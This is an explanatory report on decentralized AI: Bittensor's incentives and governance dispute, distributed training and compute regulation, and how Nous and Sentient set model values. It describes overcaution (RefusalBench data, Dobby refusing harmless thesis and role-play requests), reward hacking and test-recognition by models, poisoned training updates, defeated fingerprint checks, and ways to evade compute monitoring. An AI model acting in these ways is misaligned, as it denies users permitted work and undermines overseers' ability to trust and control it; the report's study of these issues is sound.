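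Lui and Sun also found that rewards followed stake much more closely than they followed performance. The correlation between stake and reward was 0.80–0.95 for validators (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), while the correlation between performance and reward was only about 0.10–0.30 for miners. They conclude that the network's incentives are misaligned with quality.

Their evidence for that conclusion is weaker than their evidence on stake. They measured a miner's performance by its "trust" score, which is the share of its marks that remains after the cutting. A miner that every validator agreed was mediocre would have perfect trust and, rightly, low pay. Showing that Bittensor pays for bad work would require testing the miners' answers independently. Bittensor has since stopped calculating the trust score.

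The researchers suggest capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A rich holder could get around the cap, though, by dividing the stake among several wallets.

The data end the day before an upgrade called Dynamic TAO gave each subnet its own token. A validator's influence in a subnet now depends on how much of that subnet's token is staked to it, plus 18% of the TAO staked to it on the network as a whole. Someone who wants to dominate a subnet therefore usually has to invest in it. But TAO staked on the whole network still brings some influence in every subnet, and nearly half of all TAO was staked that way in July 2026, according to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*.

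The builders also tend to treat wealth as a sign of reliability. Learn Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, part of the network's documentation, refers to "the most trusted validators (as measured by stake)". This has some logic, because the biggest holders lose most if the network produces junk and the token collapses. But an insider in a small subnet might collect rewards for months before investors noticed. Another planned upgrade, Null Consensus, would let a subnet base its miners' pay on the scores of its highest-stake validator, which would remove the protection of the median.

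### Paying people and training models

According to Bittensor's education site, Learn Bittensor, payments make it "financially rational" for participants to work honestly. Bittensor's builders use "alignment" to mean giving people such incentives to serve the network's purpose, whereas safety researchers are trying to align models.

A system can succeed at the first kind of alignment and fail at the second. Miners may run any model that scores well, so a model with a dangerous goal that gave excellent answers would earn its owner as much as a safe one, unless validators tested for the danger. A subnet could pay miners to find flaws in models, but validators would still need a way to recognize a real flaw.

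Both communities worry about a measured score diverging from what people wanted. Human feedback can teach a model to be convincing rather than right, and Bittensor's miners have a similar temptation because validators pay for answers that score well. A miner that learned to recognize a validator's test questions could answer those with an expensive model and everyone else's with a cheap one. Safety researchers likewise worry about models that behave well only when they recognize a test.

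A miner who cheats for money will probably stop when cheating stops paying, so a subnet owner can correct a bad scoring rule and see the effect within days. A model may keep what it learned from a bad reward even after developers fix it, and carry it into other behaviour, as Claude did after learning to cheat. Bittensor's mistakes should therefore be easier to reverse, though its miners are also people with a financial reason to look for the next loophole.

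Yuma consensus helps against validators who lie but does little about validators who share an honest mistake. If every validator uses a test that favours confident answers, they will agree with one another and pay miners for confidence. If one validator notices the error and gives a careful miner a higher score, Yuma consensus will cut that score, and the validator will profit only if the others later agree. Comparing validators with one another works best when their mistakes are independent, but validators in the same subnet usually follow the same owner's scoring instructions.

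Recording everything on a blockchain doesn't solve this either. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) explains that a trusted computer, such as a blockchain, can prove that a result came from running a particular program on particular data. It treats whether the program reflects what its user intended as a separate question. Bittensor's ledger can show that the network applied the payment formula correctly even when the scores were unsound.

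### Deciding which subnets to fund

The network also has to divide new TAO among the subnets, and its builders have changed the method several times. Until February 2025 the 64 largest validators decided the shares. Dynamic TAO then based each subnet's share on the price of its token. From November 2025 the shares depended on net inflow, the amount of TAO investors put into a subnet minus the amount they took out. A subnet with no net inflow got nothing, as TAO Daily's *Why NetTaoFlow Could Reshape Subnet Competition* explains. In June 2026 the network went back to using token prices, according to Learn Bittensor's *Emission*.

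The market rules assume that investors will recognize useful work and buy its token. Maymin's study shows how prices can rise for other reasons. During the period he examined, investors bought a subnet's token by adding TAO to a shared pool, and a formula set the price. If the pool holds τ of TAO and someone adds a small amount Δτ, then

percentage rise in price ≈ 2 × Δτ / τ

The price of a subnet's token is a poor measure of useful work because it depends so much on the size of the token's pool. Adding 1 TAO to a pool of 100 raises the price by about 2%, but adding it to a pool of 10,000 raises the price by only 0.02%. So when participants reinvested their rewards, the same payment raised prices more in small subnets, whatever the quality of their AI. From February 2025 to March 2026, tokens in the smallest third of subnets outperformed those in the largest third by an average of 1.01% a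 day. Maymin predicted that halving the rewards would halve this advantage, and it fell from 1.17% to 0.51%. Few people could have made much money from it, since trading costs would have wiped out the gains on a $100,000 portfolio.

Maymin also notes a feedback loop under both market rules, because subnets that attract more money receive more TAO. The builders have tried to limit some of the resulting problems. Bittensor's *Emissions* describes a penalty for subnets that withhold rewards from their miners, and a moving average that stops a new subnet from profiting at once from a sudden jump in its price. In July 2026 the builders added a gate to stop idle subnets from earning. It multiplies a subnet's share of the funding, s, by

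1 / (1 + (θ / s)³)

where θ is by default the 32nd-highest share. A subnet exactly at θ keeps half its weight. One at twice that level keeps about 89%, and one at half of it keeps about 11%, before the network adjusts the shares to add up to 100%. This should direct more money to the subnets investors favour, but it cannot make investors better judges of AI.

### The 2026 dispute over control

In April 2026 Sam Dare, one of the network's most successful builders, accused Steeves of secretly running it. Dare's company, Covenant AI, had used Bittensor to train Covenant-72B, a language model that many in the community saw as proof that the approach worked. On 9 April Dare announced that the company was leaving and called the network's governance "decentralization theatre". According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare said that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's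 subnets, taken away its power to moderate its own channels, dropped support for its infrastructure and sold tokens to put pressure on it. TAO fell 15% within two hours.

Steeves denied most of this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that he could not suspend payments and had no more privileges than other TAO holders. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because, he said, they were not running, and the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism. Others in the community turned on Dare. In the headline of *The Bittensor Schism*, TAO Daily asked whether the exit was principled or a "$10 million rug pull", meaning that developers had cashed out and abandoned their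 investors.

Both men could be partly right about the payments. In April, a subnet's funding depended on how much TAO flowed in and out of it, so selling its tokens reduced its income. Any investor with a large holding could therefore punish a subnet through ordinary trading, and Steeves needed no special power to do so. However, sales of the size he described may have had little effect.

Steeves did not answer the broader charge about governance, and the network's documentation supports much of it. Bittensor's *Governance* states that three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control upgrades and other privileged operations, and that there is no voting on the blockchain. This shows that very few people control the network's rules, including the formula that determines who gets paid, but it doesn't prove Dare's claim that Steeves controls the people who hold the keys.

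Bittensor's developers acknowledge this, describing the arrangement as a "centralized model" that helped start the network and that they must replace to fulfil its mission. They have made such promises before. A December 2024 version of Bittensor's *Governance* describes a Senate of leading validators that would have to approve every proposal, but the developers have since removed the Senate's voting system.

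Steeves first responded to the dispute by proposing another market. Under "lock-based" ownership, people who commit enough of a subnet's tokens for the long term can take over the subnet from its owner. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* gave the threshold as 10%, and an upgrade in August set it at 18%. This gives investors some protection if an owner walks away, as Dare did, but a wealthy holder could also use it to take a successful subnet from the people who built it.

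Steeves has also promised a new voting system before the end of 2026, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*. It had not appeared among the network's completed upgrades by October. Under Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, a selected group of up to 20 people could make proposals, and two of the three members of a body called the Triumvirate would have to approve each one. Sixteen of the largest stakers and sixteen leading subnet owners would then have one to two days to object, and the change would take effect automatically if fewer than 51% of them did. People who only mined or used the network would have no vote.

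## Training across scattered computers and the limits of compute regulation

Before Sam Dare's company fell out with Bittensor's co-founder, it used Bittensor's network to train Covenant-72B on computers in many places, linked by the ordinary internet. The biggest companies train their models in enormous data centers, and many plans for restraining dangerous AI depend on the assumption that anyone who trains a powerful model will need a large collection of chips that inspectors can find.

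### Why training usually happens in one place

A language model learns from its training text in batches. The chips process a batch, adjust the model's weights slightly, share the adjustments and start on the next batch. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, so companies put the chips close together and connect them with very fast cables.

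In the simplest arrangement, every machine holds a full copy of the model and studies different text, and the machines then average their adjustments. Suppose the model has 10 billion parameters and the adjustment to each takes up two bytes. The whole update is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the machines share after every step, they spend most of their time waiting:

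idle share = 160 / (10 + 160) ≈ 94%

Home connections are much slower. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, uses 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) at that speed would take about 5,000 years.

### Sharing updates less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each machine take many steps alone. All the machines start with the same weights. Each one trains on its own text for, say, 100 steps and works out how far its weights have moved in total. The machines average these movements, apply the result to the weights they started from, and begin again with the new version. In the example, they now work for 1,000 seconds between exchanges:

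idle share = 160 / (1,000 + 160) ≈ 14%

Epoch AI reports that the DeepMind researchers went as far as 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. Quality drops because the copies drift apart while they work alone, and the loss grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a third. A rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 machines would need six times as much computing as a data center to get the same result.

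Builders also make each update smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes SparseLoCo, which divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits at full precision to 896, a factor of about 146. The machine stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next update, so small changes that keep recurring are eventually sent. Between exchanges, Covenant's machines trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. Each exchange took 70 seconds.

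Machines that train this way must each have enough memory for the whole model. Other builders split the model, so that each machine runs a few layers and passes the results to the next. Smaller computers can then take part, but they have to send data during every step. As models grow and their layers get wider, communication takes a smaller share of the machines' time, because the data to send grows in proportion to the width while the computing grows with the square of the width.

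### The public training runs

Most of the best-known runs come from the startup Prime Intellect, Nous Research (whose training network is called Psyche), and teams on Bittensor. The table includes the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. Lidin and colleagues tested the first three models. The last score comes from Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which describes a model made on Bittensor in the summer of 2026.

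| Model | Parameters | Training text | Participants | Open to anyone? | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100 chips | No | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants | No | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Bittensor) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70 in all, about 17 at a time, with 8 or more B200 chips each | Yes | 67.1% |
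| Orion-100B (Bittensor) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 48 single A100 chips in 5 US data centers | No | Not reported |
| Teutonic-I (Bittensor) | 8.6 billion | Each competitor chose its own | Competitors using their own hardware | Yes | 75.3% |

INTELLECT-1 did only a little better than guessing, and Consilience did no better. But Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with a small Qwen model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute, so its low score may be due more to the modest size of the run than to the distance between the machines. Nous Research described its own run as proof that the method worked, and announced a move "from provability to performance" in *The Next Phase of Psyche*.

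Covenant-72B was a large advance on both. It roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in a data center on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B did slightly better on MMLU and worse on some tests of common sense, but its developers acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imprecise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the project impressive. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) judges that people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024 but that it looked old-fashioned by 2026.

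Because strangers could join, Covenant needed a way to reject bad updates. A validator applied a sample of the updates to the model and measured whether its predictions improved. It also compared the improvement on the text assigned to a participant with the improvement on other text, which exposed people who copied someone else's update. These checks are good at catching laziness and clumsy sabotage, but an update might still pass if it improved the model's predictions while also introducing a hidden harmful behavior.

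The run was less decentralized than its open participation suggests. The validator chose whose updates to use, and everyone exchanged them through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Renting the necessary chips also cost about $50 an hour, so Cruz complains in *Orion-100B* that "almost no one can join". Cruz's team, also on Bittensor, split a larger model among single, older chips that rent for as little as $1.25 an hour each. It reports training about 65% as fast as it would have with chips in one place.

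Orion is a test of the machinery, as Cruz says, and the team stopped it after about two days to save money. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, the network would have needed nearly four years to train on as much text as Covenant did. Cruz also points out that a full copy of the model runs on chips that cost about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant participant. This makes it cheaper to take part, but the chips are also much slower, so the training itself may not cost less. Allen and colleagues also find that builders across the field have concentrated on showing that decentralized training is feasible and have yet to compare its cost rigorously with that of training in a data center.

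Teutonic-I avoided the communication problem because its competitors pooled almost no work. Each trained the current best model further in whatever way they liked, and a challenger replaced it only if it predicted a common set of texts significantly better. Only 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded in 70 days. The winner beat Covenant-72B's average score with less than an eighth of the parameters, but nobody has independently reproduced the scores. Dendrite Holdings doesn't identify the training data or say whether anyone checked if it contained the exam questions, and it warns that no safety alignment is documented. The contest ran on the same subnet Dare's team had used for Covenant-72B. Teutonic-I's technical report lists Jacob Steeves, the co-founder Dare had accused of controlling the network, as first author.

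Scattered machines are also useful after the main training, when developers improve a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the best answers. Most of the work is producing the attempts, which each computer can do alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, though the scattered machines may not be the cause. Nous did all of the later training of Hermes 4.3 on Psyche, according to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*. The company rates it about equal to an earlier Hermes model twice its size.

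Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in one place. A company can support decentralized training in principle and still use a data center when it wants a good model quickly. Much of Prime Intellect's recent work is on tools for AI agents. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 agents rewrote one of the company's programs in two weeks. The agents used another developer's model, GLM-5.3, on Prime Intellect's hosting service.

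### The distance to the frontier

Researchers commonly estimate the computing behind a model by allowing six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this rule, training INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² operations and Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10²³. Orion-100B took only 6.6 × 10²⁰ because it was trained on so little data. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralized runs between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, a range that includes Covenant and is roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models such as Grok 4. Clark compares the perhaps 160 chips Covenant used at a time with the tens or hundreds of thousands that frontier companies use.

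Developers can train a model openly without spreading the work across scattered computers. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run that anyone could follow live, on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for any one token and was due to be trained on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times Covenant's total. The public can watch the run but does not share control of it, and the run depended on a rich donor.

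Decentralized training has grown quickly from a small base. Epoch AI estimates that the largest projects have increased their compute about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that builders can gather enough chips for this, but it sees no technical barrier, since they have not yet combined all the known ways to reduce communication between computers.

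Epoch's estimates come from two earlier projects that pooled computing power. At its peak speed, Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin's computers can't train AI, but the same money spent on AI chips, about $30 billion, could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier model when Epoch was writing. Decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000 before reaching these levels.

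Epoch says this could sustain the current growth rate for three to six years. That looks too long, because at twentyfold growth a year, a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Either way, Epoch expects decentralized training to remain behind the frontier for the rest of the decade. The 2026 runs give little reason to expect faster progress, since Covenant was already under way when Epoch made its estimate and Orion was tiny.

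### Regulating AI through its chips

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centers needed to train and run it. It takes advantage of the fact that few companies supply these chips and that large stocks of them are easy to find.

Governments can track advanced chips from the factory to their owners and inspect large data centers to learn how the chips are used. They can also impose extra duties on developers who use more than a certain amount of computing. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 20 times as many as Covenant-72B's training took.

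Some safety researchers depend on these tools because they see no other way to stop a dangerous model in time. MIRI thinks testing a finished superintelligence would be too late. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes its proposed treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would register and monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a tiny number compared with a frontier data center.

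The treaty would let people use the same chips for physics simulations, graphics or running existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish training from these other uses. MIRI's *Summary* of its recent papers describes work by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, who found measurable differences in how chips behave when running different kinds of work. Plan A and Buterin's hardware pause rely on similar control over chips.

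*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for a training threshold to be effective: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Decentralized training threatens the first condition. The second could fail even if all training stayed in data centers, because better methods steadily reduce the computing needed for a given ability. A network with a thousandth of the computing power used for frontier models might then be able to train a model capable of serious harm.

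### Insurance against monopoly, or a gap in the rules

The builders see the concentration that makes chips easy to regulate as the problem. A government that can halt a reckless company's training run can also halt a rival's or a critic's, and the few companies that own most of the chips can decide who gets to build AI at all. In *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026) presents decentralized AI as a third competitor beside the United States and China. Brukhman founded the crypto investment firm CoinFund, so he has a financial interest in decentralized AI. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, a company that develops the technology, argues that decentralized training faces no core technical obstacle.

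Researchers who study regulation see some of the same benefits. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that cheap models with many owners could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. Hospitals and other holders of private data might also contribute to a model without handing over their records. But the paper warns that a network with no central coordinator could leave authorities with nobody to hold responsible and no obvious way to stop a dangerous run. As of 2025, it had identified no training system that was fully decentralized in this sense. A determined government could have intervened through Covenant's validator or its reliance on Cloudflare.

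Builders cannot easily argue both that decentralized training will end the big companies' control of AI and that regulators have nothing to fear from it. If it stays a thousandfold behind the frontier, it will do little to prevent monopoly or undermine regulation. If it catches up, it could do a lot of both. Builders can more modestly argue that networks will produce useful open models some years behind the frontier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* accepts that governments may not need to intervene in that case, provided people develop defences against those models in the meantime. Clark can imagine many such models running on people's own devices while the most powerful ones stay with the big companies.

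Large companies can use the same techniques. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, drawing 10 gigawatts in total. The company would still own every chip, so it could get around local electricity shortages without sharing control. Governments may be interested too. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* finds that linking data centers can't make up for Europe's lack of chips, but could let Europe use the chips it has for frontier training, since no single European cluster is large enough.

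A long pause would make this gap in regulation more serious. Epoch's estimate of five and a half years assumes that the frontier keeps moving. If a treaty froze the frontier while decentralized training kept growing twentyfold a year, decentralized training would close a thousandfold gap in a little over two years. This is a pessimistic case, since the treaty would presumably also limit the networks' chip supply. But MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and Plan A would hold AI at a fixed level for about ten years, so both would have to deal with decentralized training even if it stays far behind for now.

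### What governments could do about it

MIRI's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) accepts that new methods could let developers train frontier models without large data centers, and that some might arrange their hardware to avoid registration. *The Closing Window* lists several responses. The mildest is to limit the memory of unregistered clusters, which would work best if every participant had to hold a whole copy of the model, as Covenant's participants did. Governments could also lower the cluster size at which owners must register their chips. They could go further and ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns, or assign the search to intelligence agencies, though skilled opponents might escape detection.

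These measures become more intrusive as they become more thorough. Extending rules from giant data centers to small clusters could affect university laboratories and ordinary businesses as well as a few rich companies. Asking internet providers to watch for forbidden training would add to the surveillance that many builders fear.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* favours less drastic steps. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities and share information about suspicious workloads. Export controls would still matter, because low-communication training methods let developers spread chips across more locations but don't reduce the number they need. Governments could also target the controls more narrowly at fast memory and the equipment that links chips inside a machine. The paper recommends estimating how much computing power people could pool, which would help show how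 urgent these steps are.

Mueller takes the most sceptical view, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarizes. He regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing, so he thinks governing it would require total control over the world's computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance* takes this objection seriously and warns that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade. The objection is most damaging to a worldwide halt, which fails if even one hidden project builds a superintelligence. A law requiring large companies to test their models can still do some good if a few people escape it, because the companies with the most chips will probably keep building the most capable models at sites everyone can see.

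## Nous Research, Sentient and the question of whose values a model follows

Even when training is spread over many computers, somebody has to decide what the finished model will do when a user asks for something offensive or dangerous, and which opinions it will give on disputed questions. Frontier labs make these decisions for their own models. Nous Research, which runs the Psyche training network, leaves most of these decisions to the user. Sentient, which develops open models for online communities to own, wants the community that owns a model to choose its values. Some academics, and a few researchers at the labs, would let the wider public decide or divide the decisions among many institutions.

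### Hermes and obedience to the user

Developers usually make a chatbot in two stages. They train a base model to continue any kind of text, then train it further on examples of requests and good replies. Nous does the second stage for its Hermes models. It built the two larger versions of Hermes 4 from Meta's Llama 3.1 and the smallest from Alibaba's Qwen3.

*Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes a model meant to follow instructions "exactly and neutrally", whereas commercial models may refuse on moral grounds. These include instructions in the system prompt, which an app's developer sets for the whole conversation, such as to answer everything like a pirate. Hermes is meant to adopt whatever outlook the system prompt describes. If the prompt is empty, the largest Hermes 3 model does not always act as a helpful assistant.

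Teknium and colleagues removed refusals from Hermes's training examples, along with badly formatted replies and conversations with missing turns. They evidently saw refusals as another kind of defective answer. They argue that a language model can do very little by itself, and that people give it the power to act when they build it into an application. They would therefore put the guardrails in the application. They write that "for Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime," and think that guardrails in the model close off whole lines of thought in advance.

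Nous made Hermes 3 more willing to follow instructions, but it followed them less accurately than Meta's own chatbot built from the same base model. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as writing every third word in French, the largest Hermes 3 scored 84.9 and Meta's version scored 87.1. The smallest Hermes 3 scored 62.3, compared with 80.2 for Meta's version.

*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger dataset of about 5 million examples, most of them newly written by other models. A program might take a Wikipedia article, turn it into a rap song, invent a task about the song and generate an answer. Another model then graded the answer, usually on coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone. These criteria measure how well the model did the task, not whether it should have done it.

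The team also compared how models handle role-play and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often added disclaimers or reworded their answers to fit safety rules, even when the request was plainly fictional. It calls this "policy rigidity". Hermes 4 more often stayed in character and was also unusually easy to reshape. When the developers changed the hidden label on the model's turn from "assistant" to "me" and added a suitable system prompt, its replies began to sound like a peer's. This is useful to a novelist, but it also means that the model's tone, and perhaps its caution, depends heavily on whoever writes the prompt.

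### How Nous counts refusals

Nous built RefusalBench to measure how often models refuse requests. The developers listed 32 categories of request that frontier models typically refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 classifies each answer as a refusal or not. A model earns credit for answering, except in three categories where it earns credit for refusing: harm to minors, human trafficking and exploitation, and suicide or self-harm. The scores are averages over five runs. "Reasoning" means the model works through the problem in writing before it answers.

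| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B, reasoning | 74.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, no reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 |

Hermes 4 405B and Llama 3.1 405B come from the same base model, so the gap in how often they refuse shows how much the second stage of training matters. Openness matters less than one might expect. Grok 4, a closed model, rarely refused, while gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published, refused the most.

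A high score doesn't mean the answers were good, because a useless answer counts as much as a helpful one. The test is also based on what frontier models refuse, so outside the three exceptions it doesn't distinguish excessive caution from sensible caution. The exceptions show that even Nous does not want a model to do everything its user asks. Nous set these limits itself, and they differ from the labs' limits.

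Safety researchers often report the opposite measure, the share of harmful requests that a model rejects. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a success that models now reject more than 97% of harmful requests, when the first language models rejected almost none. A model that refused only harmful requests could please both sides. But a developer needs the rejection rate to notice new dangers and RefusalBench to notice needless refusals.

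In November 2026 Nous released a model with a more definite outlook. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes how the company retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to reinforce "Western values", then measured the change with 803 prompts in seven categories of values. Nous worries that the frontier labs all have very similar worldviews. As people rely on AI agents to find facts and make judgments, agents with the same outlook could all go wrong in the same way. Amodei gives a similar reason for doubting that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Nous concludes that there should be more models with different values.

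With Arete, Nous chose the values, just as a lab does, which is a different position from neutrality. But Nous published the weights, the training data and the test, so someone who dislikes the result can see how Nous got it and train a rival. The variety among models may still be limited, because small developers tend to start from a few large companies' base models and could inherit the same blind spots.

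### Sentient's meaning of loyalty

Sentient's researchers object to the way companies set a model's values. Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025), in *Training AI to be Loyal*, complain that a few companies chose the training data and that their internal alignment teams then decided which beliefs the models would have, without asking humanity. They want AI that is loyal to the community that builds it, and define this as

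loyalty = community ownership + alignment + control

Ownership means that people need the community's approval to use the model and that community members share the income. Alignment means the model's values match the community's consensus. Control means the community can build in functions that always behave predictably. They propose combining alignment and control in the way Google's AlphaProof combines a language model, which generates mathematical proofs, with a strict formal language in which those proofs are checked.

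Ownership is hard to combine with openness, since people who have a model's weights can normally do what they like with it. Sentient's answer is a design called OML, for "open, monetizable and loyal". *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) defines these terms narrowly. "Open" means anyone can run the model on their own machine, "monetizable" means the owner can charge for each use, and "loyal" means the model enforces policies the owner has set. The owner could be a community, but the design would work just as well for a company or a government.

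In the ideal version, a user needs a permission from the owner for every question. The permission is a piece of cryptographic data that fits only that question:

with a valid permission: answer ≈ the original model's answer

without one: answer is much worse

A simple check at the start of the program would not work, because a user with the weights could delete it. The check has to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted answers, since that person could use the answers to train a copy. Under simplifying assumptions, the number of answers that would be enough for this grows in proportion to

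(complexity of the model + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where ε is the average error the copier will tolerate and δ is the chance that the copy turns out worse than that. An owner who wants protection must therefore ration answers. The strongest known method, which runs the model on encrypted data, often takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computing, so nobody can use it for a large language model yet.

Even if it worked, this would be an unusual kind of openness. A hospital could keep its patients' records on its own computers, but it would still need permission from the model's owner for each question it asked the model, and the owner could stop giving it.

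### What a fingerprint can prove

Sentient's first practical version, OML 1.0, relies on penalties. A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs an agreement and puts up a stake. It must then report each question to Sentient and get signed permission before answering.

To catch hosts that skip this step, the developers train the model on secret question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints. Each answer is plausible but slightly unlikely, so another model would probably not give it. Inspectors pose as ordinary users and ask the secret questions. A host that gives the secret answer and has no permission on record has used the model without reporting it, and it loses its stake.

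If a host fails to report a share α of its questions, the chance of catching it with n secret questions is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

A host that hides 10% of its traffic has a 65% chance of being caught after 10 secret questions and a 99.5% chance after 50. Inspectors need a large supply of questions because they can use each one only once, since the host can remove a fingerprint it has seen. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a model with about 7 billion parameters could learn about 1,000 fingerprints with little loss of accuracy, and roughly half or more survived ordinary further training.

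A matching fingerprint is good evidence that a service is running a particular model or a descendant of it, but not that the model has good values. Oh and colleagues imagine a host that takes a model devoted to free speech and retrains it to avoid politics. To punish the host, inspectors must show both that the model belongs to the community and that its values have changed, and the fingerprint establishes only the first. The same rule could punish a host for making the model more careful about dangerous requests, if the community had forbidden that change.

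Fingerprints also work only after the fact. Cheng and colleagues write that loyalty requires stopping a forbidden answer before the model produces it, so OML 1.0 falls short of their own definition. Inspectors can't query a model that someone runs in private, and a person who never signed the agreement has no stake to lose. The checks are also unreliable against a host determined to cheat. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten fingerprinting methods and made every check fail for eight of them, including Sentient's, while keeping the model useful. Two of the researchers, Oh and Viswanath, also wrote the paper on loyal AI, so they were unusually frank in publishing this result.

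### Dobby's opinions

Dobby was Sentient's first "loyal" model. To make it, the team retrained versions of Llama on material about crypto and libertarian thought, Sentient's OML paper, general tasks and some safety data. Sentient's release page for the larger model, *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B*, defines loyalty as maintaining the model's allegiance to freedom and crypto "even under immense duress".

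The duress is often just a user's request. In one of Sentient's examples, a student needs a thesis criticizing freedom of religion to avoid failing a class. Dobby refuses and proposes a thesis defending it. In another, the user asks the model to play an economics professor who thinks crypto is worthless and write the opening of a lecture. GPT-4o complies, while Dobby says it will play along and then argues that crypto is the future. A developer at Nous would presumably count both of Dobby's answers as faults, since the requests are harmless and the user doesn't get what they asked for.

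Loyalty to a community can also cost the user money. *Dobby-Mini-Leashed-Llama-3.1-8B*, the page for the smaller models, shows their answers to someone who wants to gamble for the highest returns. One answer is to put the money in Bitcoin, and the other is to buy Bitcoin, hold it and stop asking dumb questions. People who already own Bitcoin gain when others buy it. The larger model gave better advice, which was to diversify. Sentient warns that Dobby's fixed views make it less suitable for subjects that require neutrality.

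The retraining left most of the larger model's abilities intact. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam, went from 54.7% to 55.0%, but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 93.4% to 85.4%. The smaller model's score rose slightly on a stricter version of IFEval. On Sentient's own "Freedom Bench", Dobby kept to its positions much more firmly than Llama did, which shows that developers can train a model to express chosen opinions and make those opinions fairly hard to change. On a separate test of harmful requests, some guardrails broke, such as those on swearing and financial advice, but Sentient reports that Dobby still held up well against dangerous and criminal requests.

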